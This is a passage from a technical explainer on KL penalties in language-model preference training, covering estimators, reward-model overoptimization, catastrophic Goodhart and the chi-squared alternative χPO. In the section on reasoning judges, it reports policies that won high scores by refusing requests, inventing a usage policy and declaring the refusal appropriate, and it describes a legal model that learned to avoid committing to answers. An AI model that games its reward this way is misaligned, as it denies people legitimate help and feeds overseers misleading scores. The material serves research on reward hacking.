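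Small shifts add up over a long response. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the reference does, each token adds log 1.05, or about 0.049, to the log ratio between the two policies. The total is about 9.8, which means the new policy is about 17,000 times as likely as the reference to produce the whole response. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.49 points, about half the one-point lead that gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred.

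Some recipes average over the tokens instead. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, divides the sum by the response's length. The same 200-token response would then have a penalty of only 0.0024 at β = 0.05. This makes β values from different recipes hard to compare.

A given β doesn't fix the final divergence from the reference either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically during training. β rose by 2% at each update when the measured divergence was at least 20% above the target, and fell by 2% when it was at least 20% below.

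### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Programmers commonly estimate the divergence from sampled tokens in two ways. Both use q = π_ref/π, the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. The K1 estimator is −log q. The K3 estimator is q − 1 − log q, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference does, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, both equal the true divergence.

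They can nevertheless push training in different directions. A change to the policy alters the divergence by changing both the log ratio of each token and which tokens the policy samples. If the penalty is part of the reward, the learning algorithm accounts for the change in sampling. If it is part of the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes directly, the program differentiates only the formula for the tokens already sampled.

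Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show what goes wrong. With K1 in the loss, the average pull towards the reference is exactly zero, so the penalty adds only noise. With K3 in the loss, the pull in a one-step problem is that of the reversed divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's actions instead of the policy's. Training then heads for a different policy from π*:

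π_rev(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (λ − r̂(a))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The difference can be large when a rare action has a high estimate. In the four-action example with β = 0.1, π_rev plays C 74% of the time instead of 28%, and its win rate is 0.31 instead of 0.54. The reversed divergence weights C by its reference probability of only 1%, so it mostly penalizes playing A too rarely and depends little on how often the learner plays C.

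Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct pull on average; stable | No pull on average; often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong pull; partial or complete collapse | Wrong pull; stable |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) made K3 in the loss popular. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward gave better final scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, the relative gain averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task.

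In both stable versions, a larger β lowered the scores. But a small penalty steadied training when the responses came from outdated copies of the policy, which large runs often use to save time. Shah and colleagues computed rewards by comparing each final answer with the known correct one, so these results are weak evidence about β when the reward is an uncertain estimate.

### Which recipes still use it

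Many recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system that builds on GRPO, has no KL term in its objective. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing the penalty common practice. The report justifies the removal by saying that it permits less restricted updates and did not lead to overoptimization or unstable training. According to *ENIGMA* (2025), the widely used training library TRL leaves the penalty off by default in its version of GRPO.

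The penalty also takes extra memory and computation, since the program has to run the reference as well as the policy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the reference because the two models together did not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. Dropping it may have done little harm to the model's performance. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average score on five mathematics benchmarks of 53.4 with the penalty and 54.0 without it.

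Other developers keep the penalty, mainly to protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) describes a model for images and text that learned faster at first without the penalty, then got worse on a visual reasoning test as training went on. The version with the penalty did better on general benchmarks, and the researchers attribute the difference to forgetting. *CatalyticMLLM* keeps the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". *ReviewGuard* (2026) sets the coefficient to 0.1 to prevent overoptimization in a system that assists with scientific peer review.

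A KL penalty does not always make training much more stable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards that come from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence, with no outside check. In that study, a KL coefficient of 0.005 only moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open-weight model, varies the strength of the penalty by subject. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in areas such as mathematics. It also corrects the K3 estimator because a slightly older copy of the policy generated the responses. Without the correction, tokens that the current policy is much less likely to produce than the reference could get enormous weight in an update.

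Removing the penalty makes most sense where a program can check the answer, because the policy then can't exploit a reward that was estimated too high. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), however, trains a model to check mathematical proofs without a KL penalty, even though another language model supplies the reward. It uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, so the policy can still move far from where it started over many rounds.

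A KL penalty doesn't always tie a policy to a trusted baseline. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO runs used for comparison start from scratch and have no reference model, so the penalty measures distance from the copy of the policy that generated the latest responses. Without this penalty, errors rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a response. The penalty steadies each round of learning, but because the copy changes along with the policy, it doesn't keep the policy close to any trusted baseline.

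## Does a KL penalty protect against thin data?

A KL penalty protects only partly against thin data. In the four-action example, the learner with β = 0.1 did worse than the baseline because one lucky draw of C outweighed the penalty. The same effect is harder to measure in a language model because nobody knows the true quality of every response the model could write.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, defined true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. They used both PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. As optimization continued,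 the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Two simple formulas fit the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and u and v are constants that depend on the proxy,

best-of-n: gold score = d · (u − v·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (u − v·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to zero at d = u/v, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

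With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

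### Measurements on newer models

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits DPO and related methods.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores and used those judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With judges that gave a score directly, the training reward again rose while the gold judge's scores fell.

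Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also scored very highly with the gold judge, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash this way, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A gold model is a stand-in for true quality, so experiments of this kind can miss overoptimization that earns high scores from both judges. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because adding one had not improved their results.

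A small divergence doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, though if that figure is an average per token, as in some training recipes, the divergence over a whole response would be much larger.

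The most systematic recent study asks how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't be expected to bring real improvement, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

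The logarithm grows very slowly. With p = 1, 600 comparisons support a divergence of about 7, and 300,000 comparisons support about 13. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the safe divergence and raises the ceiling on quality by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues' experimental results fit this shape. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80% for one based on √M. The fit was just as close when they replaced best-of-n sampling with the closed-form KL policy. They approximated that policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

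This differs from the four-action example, where exact estimates made a much lower β worthwhile. With only four actions, more draws eventually give accurate estimates for all of them. Aouad and colleagues assume that there are far more possible responses than comparisons, so new data mostly covers new responses and some always remain unjudged.

### How far the penalty lets a response rise

The closed form shows why the penalty can fail. It gives each response a density ratio of exp(r̂/β)/Z. If scores lie between 0 and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so

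π*(a) / π_ref(a) ≤ exp( R/β )

Huang and colleagues point out that this bound can't be improved in general beyond constant factors. With R = 1, the bound allows a response to become about 7 times as likely at β = 0.5, 22,000 times at β = 0.1, and 485 million times at β = 0.05.

A modest error in the reward model is enough to use that freedom. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, except that it overrates one group of responses by a fixed amount. If the group has total probability p under the reference, it makes up more than half of the new policy's output once the error exceeds β · log((1 − p)/p). For a group that the reference produces once in a thousand responses, that threshold is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.35 at β = 0.05. Any specific long response is far less probable than that, so the penalty does resist an error confined to one exact text. It resists much less when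 the reward model overrates a whole style, such as flattery, that the reference already uses occasionally.

### A four-action case where DPO fails

Huang and colleagues turn this weakness into a counterexample. It also has four actions, but the two important ones are so rare that the dataset may contain neither. For a dataset of n = 100 comparisons, the set-up is:

| Action | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken estimate |
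|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1/(2n) = 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) = 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The learner has to choose between the true rewards and the mistaken ones, using comparisons of responses that the reference generated. A hundred comparisons involve 200 responses, so there is about a 13% chance that neither Good nor Bad appears. This chance hardly changes as n grows, because the two actions become rarer at the same rate as n increases. When neither action appears, both sets of rewards fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

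No method could reliably find Good from such data. But Safe makes up half of the reference's output, so a learner should at least be able to do about as well as always playing Safe, which earns 0.5. With the mistaken estimate, the policy that DPO returns does this:

| β | Plays Safe | Plays Bad | True average reward | Loss against always playing Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
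| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 62% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When β is small, the policy favors Bad over Safe. The two become equally likely at β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.11 here. At or below that value, the loss stays large however big n is. When β is large, the policy seldom plays Bad but keeps too much of the reference's probability on Filler. Huang and colleagues call this second kind of loss "bias".

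In this small example, a β around 0.2 is a tolerable compromise, though a designer could hardly know that in advance. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the result to every β. In that construction, DPO converges exponentially more slowly than their own method, which adds a stronger penalty than KL, even with the best β.

The counterexample describes a bad case, not the average one. If the learner broke the tie by tossing a coin, then at β = 0.05 it would be equally likely to play Good almost every time or Bad almost every time. Its reward, averaged over tosses, would be 0.5, the same as Safe's. DPO is unreliable here because it commits almost entirely to one of these two actions with no evidence about which is better.

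In the example, both the preferred and the rejected responses become less likely during training, which researchers have also seen in real DPO runs. At β = 0.1, Safe drops from 50% to 40% and Filler from 49% to 0.3%. These are the only actions in the data, and the probability they lose goes to an action that nobody judged.

Unlike a pessimistic learner's guarantees, DPO's generally need data that cover every policy it might return, including bad ones that a misleading reward estimate would favour. Good coverage of one good policy is therefore not enough to rule out failure, though DPO may still work on some thin datasets.

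The difficulty remains even if β shrinks as the data grow. Huang and colleagues argue that the bias is unacceptable in general unless β shrinks like some power of 1/n. But if β = 1/√n and R = 1, the ratio bound rises from e¹⁰ (about 22,000) with 100 comparisons to e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) with 10,000. The range of policies that the data would have to cover grows much faster than the amount of data.

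### Errors so extreme that divergence hardly registers them

In the cases so far, enough samples of the rare actions would correct the estimate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a failure that more data from the reference policy may not fix. This failure depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy have a heavy upper tail, then for any target M and any small ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

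The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Those responses then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward, whatever t is. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their total probability grew. With a heavy tail, this product goes to zero as t increases.

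The following calculation uses c = 10. The chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, the average reward rises by about 10 or more with a divergence of 0.0003. The policy behaves like the reference except in one response out of 100,000, so if true quality has a light tail, the average quality stays close to the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

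Drawing more samples from the reference policy would not expose the error, because a score above a million turns up once in 10¹⁸ responses and no dataset is that large. Some errors also come from the judges' biases, and more judgements by the same people would repeat them.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which could still bring real improvement. They worry more about set-ups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. In those set-ups, the policy can make its rare exploits more extreme, which raises its reward without increasing the divergence.

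The result reverses when the tails are light. If the reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then average true quality grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. Weakening the penalty is then harmless, even though the reward model is wrong about nearly every response.

Independence between error and quality is essential, but it is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where quality follows a normal distribution and the errors average zero at every quality level, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. The highest scores then go to responses of near-average quality with large positive errors. However strongly the learner selects for score, the quality of its choices can't rise more than about one standard deviation above average.

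Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. It was unclear whether its scores on random strings of tokens had light tails too. The researchers also searched for strings with very high scores. The best one scored 2.2, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely, at least for these models.

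Light tails don't explain everything, since Gao and colleagues still saw true quality fall. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, part of each rise in the proxy score would be noise, but the rest would be a real gain, so true quality should never fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality, so whatever pushed a proxy's score to an extreme also made the response worse. They can't rule out that the reward models in Gao's experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

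### What can be said for the penalty

Limiting the reward removes the catastrophic case. If every score lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.001% of the probability can't raise the average by more than 0.00001. But a limit doesn't help with thin data. Rewards in the running example are never above 1, and the learner still wrongly favors C. A limit can also distort the goal when real outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose rewards, if clipped, would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses.

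Not every flawed reward model makes quality peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one can't reduce quality. The effect of errors depends on whether they favour the behaviour that optimization selects. Better training of the reward model can also move the peak beyond the divergences tested. *APLOT* (2025) reports that, in a best-of-n test with a 27-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score kept rising across the whole tested range when its reward model was used.

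Early stopping is also a real defence, and a KL penalty is a convenient way to get it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the penalty with a training objective that has no reference model. With a well-tuned penalty, the divergence grew at first and then almost levelled off. Without a reference, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, even with extremely tight clipping. Developers need some measure other than the proxy score to know where to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after actual quality peaks.

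Fresh judgements of the policy's own responses add training data where it was missing. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain. A learner that has only a fixed dataset can't use this defence.

The strongest theoretical argument that a KL penalty protects against thin data uses the same ratio bound as the argument against it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, observe that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal under the penalty gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference's. If the reward model is accurate on the reference's responses, its average squared error under any such policy is at most exp(1/β) times its average squared error under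 the reference. The learner can therefore use the reward estimates as they are, without subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

Their theorem for comparison data requires at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons for a loss of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover the reference itself, which is about 1 if the reference generated them. Because ε is not squared, halving the loss takes only twice as much data, instead of the usual four times. The exponential factor is the price:

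| β | (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 1,781 |
| 0.1 | 79 billion |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

So if rewards range from 0 to 1, the guarantee is useful when the penalty is strong, but too weak to be useful at the values of β common in language model training. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with β = 1, six actions, and a learner that could collect new data as it learned. In those simulations, plain estimates did nearly as well as a more elaborate method.

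The theorem also measures loss on the KL-regularized objective, which rewards closeness to the reference. A learner can therefore meet the guarantee perfectly and still miss most of the possible improvement, as it does in the running example with exact estimates and β = 0.5.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, compare this result with one for a learner that combines a KL penalty with pessimistic reward estimates. Once the dataset is large enough for the chosen β, the single-policy concentrability of the best KL-regularized policy replaces the exponential factor. It is often far smaller, because the best policy rarely raises an action's probability as far as the ratio bound allows. In the running example at β = 0.1, the bound lets an action become 22,026 times as likely as under the reference, but the best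 KL-regularized policy makes B, the action it raises most, only 4.7 times as likely.

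## How can KL-style training be made to respect thin data?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so a single reward estimate that is too high by chance can outweigh it. Training can instead penalize large density ratios more heavily, or keep the KL penalty and lower the reward estimates that have little evidence behind them. The first approach needs only probabilities that training already computes, while the second needs a measure of evidence, which is hard to get for text.

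### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

The χ² penalty charges for the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The learner maximizes

E_π[ r̂(s,a) − β · π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ]

The average ratio in this formula is one plus the χ² divergence. In a single state, the penalty is the same as in conservative Q-learning, except that it uses the reference's probabilities instead of the recorded frequencies. Doubling a response's ratio doubles this penalty, but adds only 0.69β to a KL penalty.

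Huang and colleagues favour this penalty because the average ratio limits how far errors in the reward model carry over to a new policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward estimates on the reference's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ ε · √( E_π[ π/π_ref ] )

In the four-action example, ε is 0.080, and nearly all of it comes from C. Always playing C has an average ratio of 100, so the limit is 0.080 × √100 = 0.80, which is exactly how much the learner overestimates C. Always playing B has an average ratio of 11 and a limit of 0.27.

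The KL divergence gives no such limit. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise gives one response that the reference writes once in a million times. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but the average ratio is 101. For the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, the policy that raised the average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has an average ratio of about 100 million. If rewards have a finite variance under the reference, no policy can raise their average much while its χ² divergence stays small.

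With the 100 draws of the running example, the χ² penalty gives these policies:

| β | A | B | C | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 16% | 3% | 0.621 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 44.5% | 10.5% | 0.647 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.680 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.620 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.200 |

The best χ² setting, β = 0.01, has a win rate of 0.68, while no KL setting did noticeably better than 0.616. The χ² penalty also beats the baseline at every β above about 0.005, whereas the KL penalty needs a β above about 0.23. However, β values are not comparable across the two penalties. A policy trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.01 would play C almost every time, as does one trained with a χ² penalty at β = 0.001.

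Like the KL penalty, the χ² penalty ignores counts. It works better here because it penalizes very large ratios heavily, and in this dataset the action with the least evidence also has the smallest reference probability. If the estimates for A, B and C were exact, the same β = 0.01 would score 0.782, so this setting does well with both small and large datasets. But a designer who doesn't know the true win rates could not have identified this setting.

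### The one-line change to DPO

DPO works because the KL formula expresses a response's score through its density ratio. A pure χ² penalty breaks this link whenever it sets a probability to zero, as it does for A at β = 0.005, because many different low scores lead to the same zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty of the same weight, which keeps every probability above zero. If z is the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), and the χ² divergence has a factor of one half, the best policy satisfies

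r̂(s,a) = β · φ(z) + a constant for the prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z

Their method, χPO, is DPO with φ(z) in place of log z. The chance of preferring a₊ to a₋ becomes

P(a₊ preferred) = σ( β · φ(z₊) − β · φ(z₋) )

The published version also clips the difference inside σ, so that no pair of responses can imply an impossibly large gap in reward.

The extra z greatly reduces how far a preference can move the policy. Suppose the rejected response keeps its reference probability and the preferred one scores one point higher. At β = 0.1, DPO has to make the preferred response 22,000 times as likely as before, but χPO only 8.8 times. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the mixed penalty caps every response's ratio at 1 + R/β, while KL alone caps it at exp(R/β).

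A designer can therefore lower β as the dataset grows and still keep the ratio bounded. If R = 1 and β = 1/√n, the largest possible ratio rises from 11 with 100 comparisons to only 101 with 10,000.

In the counterexample, DPO at β = 0.05 chose an unseen bad response 99.5% of the time. The χPO formula chooses that response 5% of the time and the safe one 95%. Both policies start from the same mistaken reward estimate, but χPO's loss relative to always choosing the safe response is 0.03, compared with 0.50 for DPO.

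### What χPO guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's loss compared with any policy π is at most a constant times

c · √( C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β · C^π + c² · log(|Π|/δ) / (β · n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C^π is the average density ratio of π. The average ratio is a milder measure of single-policy concentrability than the largest ratio, though the two are equal for a policy that always plays one action. The first term is estimation error. The second comes from staying too near the reference and grows with β. The third comes from overoptimization and grows as β shrinks. The terms balance when β is proportional to 1/√n, and the loss then also shrinks as 1/√n.

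The loss is measured in true reward, with no bonus for staying close to the reference. The reference's C^π is 1, so the theorem also implies that χPO can't do much worse than the reference once there is enough data.

The result requires that the reference generated the responses and that the family of models contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. The factor c includes e^(2R), which is 7.4 for rewards between 0 and 1 but about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. This term arises because comparisons give little information about the size of a reward gap when one response nearly always wins. It also appears in earlier analyses of the same preference model. The best β depends on the true rewards and on the coverage of the policy to be matched, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data.

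χPO's guarantee also assumes that people's preferences follow from a single score per response. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no such score exists. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a good result just because the data covers one good policy well. Their self-play version of χPO drops the assumption, but its guarantee requires the data to cover, for every rival policy, a policy that does well against it.

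### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a collection of human judgements of summaries. The reference was a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, and training used about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
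|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO holds up better under bad settings. With β = 0.005 and four passes, it still won about half its comparisons, while DPO lost nearly all of its own.

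Part of that gap comes from using the same β for both methods. A given β restrains the model more in χPO than in DPO, and the χPO models stayed much closer to the reference. A developer who can tune β on fresh judgements would get almost the same result from DPO.

The tested method also differs from the one in the theorem. Large density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used a more general formula with two extra parameters and searched a small grid of values for each setting. DPO had no comparable extra parameters to tune. In five of the six settings, they used z^(1/4) in place of z, which gives a penalty between KL and χ². They sketch how a similar guarantee would hold for this version, with a slower rate.

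A designer who wants a separate reward model can apply the χ² penalty directly with an algorithm such as PPO. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that replaces π/π_ref in the penalty with π/(π_ref + hπ), where h is a small constant. The penalty on any response then cannot exceed β/h. Without this cap, a few sampled responses with very large values of π/π_ref could dominate the estimated penalty.

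### Lowering the rewards before applying the KL formula

The other repair keeps the KL penalty and adds a lower confidence bound, the device that pessimistic offline reinforcement learning uses. Zhao and colleagues call their algorithm KL-PCB, for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits. Ji and colleagues give a version for problems small enough to count:

1. Count each state-action pair and average its recorded rewards.
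2. Subtract √( 4 log(2|S||A|/δ) / N(s,a) ) from the average. A pair with no data gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.
3. Multiply each action's reference probability by exp(lowered reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

Only the second step is new, and it links the policy to the counts.

With the Hoeffding margins that the pessimistic learner used earlier, the lowered rewards are 0.44 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.48 for C. At β = 0.1 the policy plays A 98% of the time and B 2%, and C practically disappears. The win rates are:

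| β | KL penalty alone | KL penalty with lowered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| 0.1 | 0.543 | 0.604 |
| 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.601 |

A small β is no longer dangerous, because it now leads the learner to always play A. But every result is slightly below the baseline's 0.614, because the margin after nine draws of B is so wide that the learner plays B less often than the baseline did. Ji and colleagues' algorithm uses a penalty nearly three times as wide, to allow for noisier rewards, and at β = 0.1 the algorithm would play A more than 99.9% of the time.

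The margins shrink automatically as data accumulate. After 10,000 draws with accurate estimates, the learner at β = 0.1 plays B 35% of the time and has a win rate of 0.669. The KL penalty with exact estimates gives a win rate of 0.685 at the same β, so lowering the rewards now reduces the win rate by only 0.016. The learner would still need a smaller β to get close to B's win rate of 0.80.

### How much data the combination needs

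The proof by Zhao and colleagues shows why the subtraction helps. The learner's loss on the KL-regularized objective is at most 1/β times the average squared error of its reward estimates, where the average is taken under the policy that is best for some unknown blend of the true and estimated rewards. If some estimates are too high, that policy may favour the actions with the least accurate estimates, so the data would have to cover every policy that is best for some blend. If the subtraction makes every estimate too low, the average squared error is largest when the blend consists only of true rewards, so the data have to cover only the best regularized policy for the true rewards.

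Ji and colleagues turn this into nearly exact rates. Let C be the largest density ratio of the best regularized policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is

|S||A|C / (βn) when β is above about √( |S||A|C/n )

√( |S||A|C/n ) when β is below it

They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the loss takes twice as much data with a strong penalty and four times as much with a weak one. In the running example at β = 0.1, C is 4.7, so the faster rate would begin at roughly 1,900 draws.

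When the penalty is weak, earlier lower bounds did not depend on the number of actions. Ji and colleagues recover this dependence by considering ties. Suppose 10 of 30 equally common actions are tied for best. A learner without a penalty can settle on any one of them, which gives a density ratio of 30. The best KL-regularized policy spreads its probability over all ten, so its ratio is 3, even when the penalty is almost zero. C can therefore be low even when there are many actions to tell apart.

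Zhao and colleagues' own bound also covers problems where a model must generalize between states. It replaces the count with the most that two reward functions can disagree at a given state-action pair while nearly agreeing on the reference policy's data. For problems small enough to use counts, Ji and colleagues' version needs up to |S||A| times less data.

### What the fast rates measure

These rates describe how quickly the learner approaches the best KL-regularized policy, a target that itself moves towards the reference as β grows.

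To translate such a result into true reward, one has to add a penalty term: compared with any policy π, the learner's loss in true reward is at most its regularized loss plus β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). For always playing B, the added term is 2.4β. If a designer wants the total loss against B to be at most 0.1 and allots half of it to each part, β can be at most 0.05/2.4, or about 0.021. To halve the total, the designer has to halve both β and the regularized loss. The data requirement is inversely proportional to each of them, so it quadruples, and the advantage over the ordinary rate disappears.

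Another theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows the effect of the yardstick more clearly. With a χ² penalty and plain reward estimates, the regularized loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n whatever the data cover. Their explanation is that the penalty keeps both the learned policy and the best regularized policy close to the reference. Their simulations support this. When the reference covered good actions less well, the loss rose under a KL penalty but hardly changed under a χ² penalty. This is because the regularized target hardly uses a rarely tried good action, not because a learner can find one without data on it.

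The same caution applies to the reversed divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which training follows when programmers put the K3 estimator in the loss. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines this "forward" divergence with the same count-based subtraction. The regularized loss again shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the data have to cover only the best regularized policy. The proven data requirement grows with C², but the corresponding lower bound does not depend on C, so the true dependence on coverage is unknown.

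Subtracting a margin from the rewards matters even more with the forward divergence. In the running example at β = 0.1, subtracting the Hoeffding margins, with a floor of zero, raises the win rate from 0.31 to 0.606, and the policy plays A 96% of the time. The forward divergence also stays finite when a policy takes actions that the reference never takes, so the learner has to exclude actions like D explicitly, whereas the ordinary KL penalty rules them out by itself.

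| Method | Loss measured in | Policy that the data must cover | Data needed to halve the loss |
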